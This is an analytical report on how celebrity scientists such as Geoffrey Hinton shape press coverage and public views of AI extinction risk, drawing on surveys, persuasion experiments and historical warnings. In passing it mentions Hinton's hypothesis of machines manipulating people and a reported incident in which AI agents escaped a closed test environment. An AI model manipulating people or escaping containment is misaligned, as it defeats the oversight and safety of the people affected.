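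### Visible scientists and celebrity scientists

In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell, an American scholar of science journalism, asked why a few researchers, such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the chemist Linus Pauling, were so often in the news. She found that these researchers took controversial positions on hot topics, spoke well, had a colourful image, and had already earned a solid reputation as scientists.

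Linus Pauling's career shows that a scientist's reputation can attract press coverage without making his claims more reliable. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 for his work on chemical bonds. Reporters listened when he campaigned against nuclear weapons tests and later when he recommended large doses of vitamin C against the common cold. He was right that fallout was dangerous but, as later trials showed, largely wrong about vitamin C.

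Hinton meets all of Goodell's conditions, and he is especially good at comparisons. He told the conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2023 that a much cleverer machine could manipulate people as easily as a parent manages a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and does not realise that he could refuse both. Such a comparison is well suited to a reporter on a tight deadline. It helps readers imagine how such manipulation might feel, but it gives no reason to think that a machine would attempt it.

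Declan Fahy, an Irish scholar of journalism, extended the idea in *The New Celebrity Scientists* (2015), which covers Stephen Hawking, Richard Dawkins, Neil deGrasse Tyson and others. In his account, a visible scientist becomes a celebrity when the press treats their private life and public work as one story, when their name sells books and programmes, and when they come to represent a larger idea. Fahy thought this could help science by drawing the public into debates it would otherwise ignore.

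Profiles of Hinton are much like this. Metz interviewed him in the dining room of his Toronto home. Will Douglas Heaven visited him around the same time for a magazine profile, which ends with Hinton at the door on a wet, grey day, saying, "Enjoy yourself, because you may not have long left," and then chuckling. It is a wonderful ending, but readers learn nothing from it about how likely the disaster is.

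### Charismatic authority

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's authority. The first is legal or rational, as with a judge who holds office under known rules. The second is tradition, as with a hereditary king. The third is *charisma*, the belief that a particular person, such as a prophet or war hero, has extraordinary gifts.

The anthropologist Beth Singler used this scheme in 2018 to explain why the public listened to Musk and Hawking on the dangers of AI, although neither built AI systems. She argued that AI safety researchers justify their views to one another by reasoning, and named Bostrom as the prime example. The famous figures also moved people emotionally, and their success in other fields gave them further credibility. She suggested that some of the charisma might come from the subject itself, because people have long told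 stories about the end of the world.

Singler's main example was a rumour that robots in Japan had shot dead 29 of the scientists building them and that the authorities had covered it up. A UFO investigator made the claim in a talk at a convention in California, and she played clips of Musk and Hawking to support her point about the dangers of AI. Neither man had anything to do with the story, but anyone could use their fame to support a claim.

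Hinton has a stronger claim to be heard than Musk or Hawking because he helped invent the technology. In Weber's terms, he has some rational authority, which his prizes certify, and some charismatic authority, which comes from leaving Google. Listeners moved by his charismatic authority may easily believe they are responding to the rational kind.

Weber also thought that charisma needs constant proof, and that followers drift away from a prophet whose miracles stop. Someone who warns of extinction can never get that proof from the event itself, because nobody would be left to convince. People do see AI becoming more capable, as Hinton expected, and they may count each advance in his favour. But greater capability confirms only part of what he says, and doesn't settle whether people will lose control of AI.

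### The godfather and his regrets

Jake Tapper introduced Hinton as the so-called "Godfather of A.I." in an interview that CNN (2023) broadcast the day after the news of his departure. The label can now replace his name. In the autumn of 2026, articles by Kennedy, Ma and Wood all had headlines about what the godfather of AI was saying, without naming him.

"Godfather" is a vaguer description than "winner of the Turing Award". It suggests that Hinton is the senior figure in a family and is partly responsible for how the child turns out, and since the *Godfather* films it has also carried a hint of menace. Fortune also calls Bengio an "AI godfather", and other outlets use the term for LeCun, so the press applies it to people on both sides of the dispute about extinction.

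The label goes with a familiar story in which an inventor sees what he has made and repents. Readers know it from *Frankenstein* and from the life of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Metz's article followed this story closely. Metz describes a journey from "groundbreaker to doomsayer", according to the text that web forum users copied into *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton had regrets and consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

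On the day the story came out, Hinton objected on Twitter to Metz's implication that he had left Google in order to criticise it, according to Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023). He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". At the conference in Massachusetts, he first said that it was time to retire because his memory was getting worse with age and he kept forgetting things when he wrote programs.

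Hinton's regret was milder than press accounts of a repentant scientist suggest. When reporters asked about it after his Nobel Prize, he distinguished between regretting something one knew to be wrong and regretting something that may turn out badly but that one would do again. His regret was of the second kind. The press presented Hinton as repentant, although Bengio's remarks come closer to repentance. Fortune reports that Bengio has spoken of guilt.

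Journalists did not invent the story. Hinton did say he had regrets, and he wanted to warn people. But journalists tend to choose facts that fit a plot. His old age and his praise for his employer do not fit the story of a man who turns against his creation, and most readers will have missed them. He also complained about a headline from CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, which paired his warning that AI could wipe out humanity with the remark that there was money to be made in the meantime. He pointed out that the remark had come from a journalist, which readers would not know.

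Journalists' respect for an eminent older scientist can also lead them to ask soft questions. On the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Scott Pelley asked Hinton whether AI systems have experiences of their own and make decisions based on them. "In the same sense as people do, yes," Hinton replied. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through the exchange and complained that Pelley should have pressed Hinton much harder on how unreliable the systems were and how much they simply imitated their training data. Many philosophers and neuroscientists would dispute Hinton's answer, but viewers could not have learned this from the interview.

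Hinton sometimes points out the limits of his expertise himself. When Tapper asked him what regulation should look like, he said he was no expert on that and was "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us".

### Women and the critics of present harms

Women made up 6% of the Reuters Institute sample (18 of 300 researchers) and received 6.7% of the mentions. Brennen and colleagues drew the sample from academic citations before they looked at newspapers, so the 6% reflects an existing imbalance in the field. It is not evidence of a press bias against female experts, although Ryazanov and colleagues cite it as such. Coverage of the women differed by country. In the US, eight women received 11.4% of the mentions, and being a woman was associated with about four times as much coverage in the statistical model. In the UK, ten women received 1.4% of the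 mentions. With so few women, one or two well-known researchers can produce either result.

A more serious complaint is that the press overlooks researchers who study the harm AI already does, many of whom are women. Timnit Gebru is the usual example. She and Joy Buolamwini, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), the programs were wrong about as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of white men. Gebru later worked at Google on a paper warning, two years before ChatGPT, that large language models, the kind of system behind it, would pick up and amplify the prejudices in the internet text they were trained on. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and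 she lost her job in the dispute that followed. Google maintains that she resigned.

Tapper raised Gebru's case with Hinton on CNN and asked whether he wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers. Tapper referred to Gebru as a man, and Hinton corrected him. Hinton then said that her concerns were "rather different" from his and that speaking out was easier after leaving a company. He said the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over.

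The replies were angry. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had helped organise protests at Google before leaving in 2019. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not supported colleagues when they were taking real risks. She said the first and most specific warnings about AI had generally come from women, especially women of colour, and that the public ignored them until it could say "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague, told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that being able to skip over present discrimination and worry about "something farther off" was a privilege.

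Hinton stood by his position, telling Rolling Stone India that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that being replaced as the planet's most intelligent beings was a more serious threat to humanity. He also said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

Hinton and Whittaker meant different things by "existential". Hinton meant a threat to everybody's survival, and in that sense his ranking is correct, because biased software will not end the species. Whittaker's point was that losing a job or going to prison because of a faulty program threatens the existence of the person it happens to. Someone could accept Hinton's ranking of severity and still think that the harm from biased software deserved attention first, because Gebru and Buolamwini had measured error rates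 in products that companies were already selling, whereas Hinton was making a forecast.

Some of the other arguments are weaker. The Daily Dot reported a complaint on social media that Hinton was raising the same concerns that Gebru had lost her job over. The complaint is wrong, as both Hinton and Gebru would agree. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who fear a takeover tend to be rich, white or male enough not to suffer from ordinary inequality. That may well help explain why they worry more about a takeover than about other things, but it doesn't make a takeover any less likely.

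"Overlooked" is also too strong a word for Gebru herself. Two weeks after she lost her job, MIT Technology Review (2020) assumed that all its readers had heard "some version of the story", and by then about 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition on her behalf. *Time* put her on its list of the hundred most influential people of 2022, with a tribute by Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines. In May 2023, the *Guardian* ran an interview in which Gebru compared the AI boom to a gold rush, and Fortune (2023) reported on it.

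Her subject also received a fair amount of coverage. About a quarter of the newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues examined from the year before ChatGPT brought up bias, marginalisation or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, which Hinton later warned about.

The complaint is stronger for the months after ChatGPT's launch. The newsletter Disconnect argued in May 2023 that the fascination with Hinton was distracting people from the power AI gives employers and from its effects on the environment. Nielsen reports a similar argument by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the coverage an "AI panic". In the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, the share of language about warnings tripled after the launch. Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. The share about broad or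 unspecified threats from AI rose from about 15% to about 29%. But the share about specific dangers such as fraud and abuse also rose, and contributed more to the overall shift. The total number of articles had also risen about sixfold, so present harms could get more coverage than before even if their share of it fell.

The critics' complaint that reporters seldom call them is better supported. Activists appeared in 8 of the 208 articles in the study by Vicsek and colleagues, and people from civil society made up 3.5% of those whom the *New York Times* mentioned in Barakat's count. Former employees of technology companies, including Gebru, appeared in 32 of the 208 articles. Reporters evidently like critics who have left the companies, and in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had also helped to invent the technology, announced that he had left Google.

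## What the public makes of the warnings

People who read or hear that AI could wipe out humanity rate that danger somewhat higher afterwards, at least for the few minutes that most experiments last. They still worry more about present harms such as bias and lost jobs. Americans trust university researchers more than AI companies to guide them on AI safety. Researchers have apparently not measured how much of a warning's effect comes from the fame of the person giving it.

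### Whom people trust on AI

Americans think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of between 1,500 and 1,750 US adults to rate scientists on 13 points. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always more favourable. Some of the average scores were:

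| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues mostly stress unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored lowest, but the gap in trustworthiness is about as large. The gap in competence is much smaller. Respondents seem to think that AI scientists are technically competent but to doubt that they are careful or honest enough. These views barely changed between February 2024 and February 2025.

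Views of AI scientists also depend less on politics than views of other scientists do. In 2025 liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. The gap for climate scientists was 1.32 points in 2023. A warning about AI therefore reaches an audience that has not yet split along party lines. That audience also partly believes the warning already, since it shares Hinton's view that his field is producing things nobody intended.

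*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, seems to show the opposite. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that Tegmark co-founded. University AI researchers were among the people respondents trusted most for guidance on AI safety. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% chose researchers at universities or non-profits, or international bodies. Respondents trusted AI companies and their leaders much less, and one in five trusted nobody.

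Both results can be true because the surveys made different comparisons. Walter and colleagues compared AI scientists with other scientists, whereas Bryson Gillette's respondents compared them with other sources of advice about AI, such as company executives and technology journalists. Someone who rates AI scientists as moderately trustworthy may still prefer them to the head of a company. The surveys also used different terms, and "AI scientist" may bring to mind somebody at OpenAI, while "AI researchers at universities" excludes such people.

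The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation, and the survey's descriptions of advanced AI mentioned that critics warn of "extreme risks". This may have led respondents to express more concern about danger, but it seems less likely to have affected how they ranked their advisers.

Many Americans evidently worry about AI without deferring to anyone who warns about it. Among respondents who were very concerned about its long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody, compared with 35% of those who had never used AI.

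### Why it matters who is speaking

Psychologists use the term *source credibility* for an audience's belief that a speaker knows the subject and is honest about it. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles on current disputes, including one on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article had two versions with opposite conclusions, and each version was attributed to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. The sources for the submarine article were Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

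Hovland and Weiss had collected the students' opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, and asked again after the reading. They subtracted the cases in which a student moved away from the article's conclusion from those in which a student moved towards it. The net change was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. It was 36% for Oppenheimer and 0% for *Pravda*. The students learned equally many facts from both kinds of source, so the name affected how readily they accepted the conclusion. Oppenheimer's name appeared on both versions of the article, so it could lend weight to either answer.

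The main analysis covers only 61 students, and just 25 of them read about submarines under Oppenheimer's name. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The experiment also had no version without a named source, and Hovland and Weiss admitted that they could not tell whether respect for the trusted sources had raised agreement or suspicion of the others had lowered it. They thought suspicion the likelier explanation. If they were right, the experiment is a better guide to how people respond to a warning from a distrusted company than to how much a Nobel Prize adds to a scientist's warning.

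Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net effect had fallen to about 12%, while the distrusted sources' had risen to 14%. Hovland and Weiss called the rise a "sleeper effect" and suggested that students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the source they had rejected. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) repeated such an experiment seven times with 656 people and found no sleeper effect. The trusted source's effect did fade, at least when people did not have counterarguments ready. Greenwald and other colleagues later produced a sleeper effect, but mainly when people learned that the source was unreliable only after reading the argument.

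A single interview with Hinton may therefore have little lasting effect. But he repeats his warning every few weeks, whereas the experiments presented their messages only once. Hovland and Weiss also expected people to remember the source when a speaker is closely associated with an opinion, as Hinton now is with the dangers of AI.

Listeners also consider what a speaker stands to gain. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement proved very persuasive. The audience couldn't put his position down to self-interest, so the easiest explanation was that he believed it and had good reason to. Similarly, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found in 1978 that participants judged a speaker less biased, and changed their minds more, when he took a position they had no reason to expect from his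 background or his audience.

Hinton's departure from Google fits this pattern well, whether or not listeners are right to treat it as evidence. The heads of AI companies are a harder case. An executive who says his own product might kill everybody appears to be speaking against his interests, but a suspicious listener can easily find a motive, because the claim also makes the product sound powerful and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more.

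### What a warning does to beliefs

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest experiments on extinction warnings in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments online in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

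The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). Participants in the third experiment also gave ratings on a ten-point scale. Those rose by 0.31, but the rise could have been due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The effect is probably real but small, about as expected from five headlines.

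Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction slightly increased people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In the second, the headlines lowered ratings of those harms' severity by 0.42 points out of ten. That result was borderline, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. With or without the headlines, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

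This answers part of the complaint. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a parliament has limited time, so warnings of extinction might still crowd out other subjects there. An experiment on individual readers cannot detect that effect.

Longer material may have more effect than headlines. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, had 500 people read an article or watch a video about the danger. The videos included clips of Musk and Hawking. Before and after, she asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. But the study had no control group, and participants who answered the same question twice within minutes,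 with alarming material in between, could have guessed what the researcher expected. The items also differed in their arguments and format as well as their speakers, so the effect of Hawking's fame can't be separated from these other influences.

A study of an event at Harvard in March 2026 had similar weaknesses. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analysed answers from the 89 people whose before-and-after surveys they could match.

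The median extinction estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. Respondents had to choose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only stay the same or jump to the next range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which makes disaster more likely than if governments stepped in.

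Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Perhaps the experts already knew the arguments and had made up their minds, but ten people are too few to show much. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, after about an hour with one speaker.

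The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates the following year. There was again no control group, and some listeners may have said they were persuaded out of politeness. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. Still, some listeners probably did change their minds, and Soares is much less famous than Hinton. An argument can evidently have some effect without a Nobel laureate making it, though Harvard's name may have helped.

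### Why extinction is a hard message to sell

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

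Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test did not examine any of these, and the idea that people avoid reminders of death fits its results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Lack of personal experience is a better explanation, since most people have a job or know a child.

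The method only shows which messages people prefer to others, so a participant who repeatedly picks jobs over extinction may find both convincing, or neither. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or write to a politician. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health theme's score. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raised concern a little even though people cared more about other things.

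An event that has already happened may persuade people more than a prediction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the research firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reaction to each part of a message. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

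For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face attack, including the agents' escape from a closed test environment. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

The comparison is suggestive, but Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. It had also changed other parts of the script. The August version, for example, admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. The groups also do not show that conservatives ignore experts, because participants may have distrusted Musk, Altman and Amodei for running companies that build AI. Hinton does not run a company, and in his *Atlantic* interview a month later he both gave a warning and cited the Hugging Face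 attack.

### The missing experiment on fame

To find out what fame adds to a warning, researchers would have to give people the same warning under different names. The closest experiment on AI is in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025). They showed 2,142 Americans a text about AI's good or bad effects on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet, and compared them with a group that read nothing.

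What the text said affected people's opinions far more than whether it came from a scientist or the news. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The source made a clear difference to only one outcome, the appeal of a refrigerator with AI, and with so many outcomes tested, that result could easily have arisen by chance.

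Hinton's name may still make a difference. The scientist in the experiment was not a celebrity, and the news text reported scientists' findings, so both versions drew on the credibility of science. Readers may also rely less on a name when judging a claim about electricity use than when judging a warning that machines might take over the world.

A scientist's fame also influences only people who have heard of the scientist. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites research finding that Americans often cannot name any living scientist. Hinton is probably better known than most, but many people who come across his warning will know nothing about him except what the article tells them. They have to judge his standing from a description such as "Nobel laureate" or "godfather of AI", which a journalist could attach to anyone who qualified.

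The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take one paragraph of warning and attribute it at random to Hinton, to the head of an AI company, to an unknown professor or to nobody, much as the editor of the finance journal did with Smith's and Inoua's paper. Suppose that extinction estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points between two names at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need for each name is

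2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090.

Testing four versions would take about 4,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any advantage lasts. Until somebody runs this test, claims that the public listens to Hinton because he is famous rest on analogy with studies of peer reviewers and Yale students.

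### How worried Americans are

Most Americans have heard about AI, but few expect it to benefit the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adults from February and March 2026. In the survey, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

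A survey taken once cannot show that the warnings caused this concern, and people had many other reasons to worry. In the same survey, 41% of those with jobs were worried about losing work to AI, and 49% of all respondents opposed new data centres in their area. By then, 67% had used AI within the past month and could judge some of it for themselves. Even a rise in concern after a famous warning would be weak evidence that the warning caused it, because AI itself keeps changing.

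Fear of extinction is also common, though it may not weigh heavily on people. A YouGov poll of March 2025, cited by the Future of Life Institute, found that 37% of US adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. In a Seismic Foundation survey of five countries three months later, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on that survey, also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a joint statement about the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

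People who don't fear extinction may still want the measures that Hinton and others ask for. In July 2026, participants in the Engagious groups rejected or doubted much of the case for catastrophic risk, but they supported all six policies put to them, including government testing of AI systems and a switch to turn them off in a crisis.

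## How personal warnings reach governments

A well-known scientist can seek government action without first persuading the public, by writing to a president, speaking to legislators or signing an open letter that ministers will read about in the news. Officials have often listened to such warnings because the scientist was famous, but what governments did next usually depended on other things, such as a war, a drought or who paid for the research. People can easily give the scientist's fame too much credit, because any policy that follows a warning looks like a result of it. Better evidence of influence is a record of officials acting on the warning, or a comparison with what happened when the same person gave a similar warning at another time.

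### Three older warnings

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In early 1939 he and others in New York found that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs, and he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Few people in Washington knew his name, so in July he went to see Albert Einstein on Long Island. Einstein had not thought of a chain reaction in uranium until Szilard explained it to him. He signed a letter Szilard had drafted to President Roosevelt, and Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered it in October.

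Roosevelt replied to Einstein's letter that he had convened a board to look into the matter, and it met ten days after Sachs's visit. But the government put only $6,000 into the experiments at first, and the work moved slowly until 1941. By then a committee of British scientists had calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of a rare form of uranium and might be ready before the war ended. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October. The British calculation probably did more to start the Manhattan Project than Einstein's name, which had got Szilard a committee.

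In March 1945, Einstein signed another letter to Roosevelt for Szilard, who wanted to warn the president about a nuclear arms race. Roosevelt died in April before acting on it. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who took little interest. Einstein was as famous as he had been in 1939, but this time Szilard was asking for restraint in a programme that had nearly succeeded.

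None of the molecular biologists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 was as famous as Einstein. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. Paul Berg of Stanford had postponed one of his own experiments for this reason. In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest kinds of work, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The roughly 140 people at Asilomar agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health drew on this agreement for the rules it imposed on the researchers it funded.

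Berg's group had two advantages that other scientists who issue warnings usually lack. They were warning about their own experiments, so they could stop doing them, and a single agency funded so much of the field that it could enforce the rules through its grants. Fame mattered less, since Berg did not win his Nobel Prize until 1980. Hinton and Bengio are more famous but in a weaker position, because companies build the most capable AI systems and would carry on without them.

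James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate laboratory, told a Senate committee on 23 June 1988 that he was 99% confident the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. The *New York Times* put his testimony on its front page. Hansen had given senators much the same message in 1986 and 1987, but few people noticed. By June 1988 a severe drought had hit American farms, and on the day of the hearing the temperature in Washington came close to 100 °F (38 °C). The weather seems to explain the added attention better than Hansen's reputation, which had hardly changed in seven months.

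Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later that year. Their governing bodies had taken the first steps in 1987, after a series of scientific meetings, so its founding can't simply be credited to Hansen. Governments nominate the IPCC's authors and approve the summary of each report line by line. This process is slow, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown.

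### The warnings people forget

People who defend today's warnings often cite such cases, but they remember these cases partly because the warnings seem to have been right. Even these three have a mixed record. Germany never came close to building a bomb. The epidemic that some of the biologists feared didn't happen, and nobody can be sure whether the precautions prevented it or the danger was always small.

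In 1976, a soldier in New Jersey died of a swine flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford consulted experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. Both were heroes to the American public, and they stood beside Ford when he announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the shot. The pandemic never arrived, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Preparing for a pandemic may still have been reasonable given what the experts knew in March, but Salk and Sabin's fame did not make the forecast more accurate.

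*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counter-terrorism chief Richard Clarke and the former diplomat R. P. Eddy, is the best-known attempt to learn from ignored experts. Its first half describes seven people who foresaw disasters, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. These people tended to be proven experts who relied on data, felt personally responsible and were often anxious or abrasive. Their warnings tended to concern something that had never happened before, and nobody in authority clearly had the job of responding. Clarke and Eddy combined such features into a "Cassandra coefficient" for judging new warnings.

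All seven disasters happened, so the cases can help estimate how common the traits are among experts who were right, but not among experts whose disasters never came. Judging whether the traits help identify correct warnings requires both figures. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 serious warnings are right, and that 90% of the people behind them (45 people) have the traits. If 60% of the people behind the 950 wrong warnings (570 people) also have the traits, a warning from someone who has them has a 7% chance of being right, barely more than the 5% for any warning. If only 10% of the people behind the wrong warnings have them, the chance is 32%.

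One of the seven was Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who warned in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. She had the same traits in 2010, when she predicted that 50 to 100 or more American cities and counties would default on large debts within a year, but nothing of the kind happened.

The book's second half is a fairer test, because it covers seven warnings whose outcome nobody knew in 2017. They include Hansen's warning about rising seas and one about AI from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The journalist Laurie Garrett's warning about pandemics came true within three years, but pandemics recur and many others had predicted one, so this success is weak evidence for the method. Clarke and Eddy's proposal for a small White House office to investigate such warnings does not depend on the coefficient. Investigating a warning costs little, and it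 could be worthwhile even if most of the warnings turned out false.

### Three joint statements on AI

Since 2023, researchers have mostly approached governments about AI in groups. Three public statements attracted the most attention:

| Date and organiser | Demand | Leading signatories |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, by government order if necessary | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak |
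| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis |
| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon |

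*Superintelligence* means AI that is better than people at practically every mental task.

No leading company paused in response to the March letter, and few signatories had expected one to. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 143 early signatories about their reasons; 37 replied and 21 gave interviews. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, had signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the letter's well-known signatories would bring publicity. Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of it described, and were more worried about disinformation, fraud and careless engineering.

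The letter's signatories wanted attention, above all from regulators. Some also hoped to make it easier for companies to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroscientist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" and had probably slowed them down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know.

The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec drew many of the names from their own university, so the mix of opinions may be unusual. But a signature can clearly mean much less than full agreement. The institute had personally approached hundreds of experts before publication, and their names gave the letter credibility. Within two months the letter had more than 50,000 signatures. An official could fairly infer from the signatures that many experts wanted governments to pay attention to AI, but not that thousands of them expected it to escape human control.

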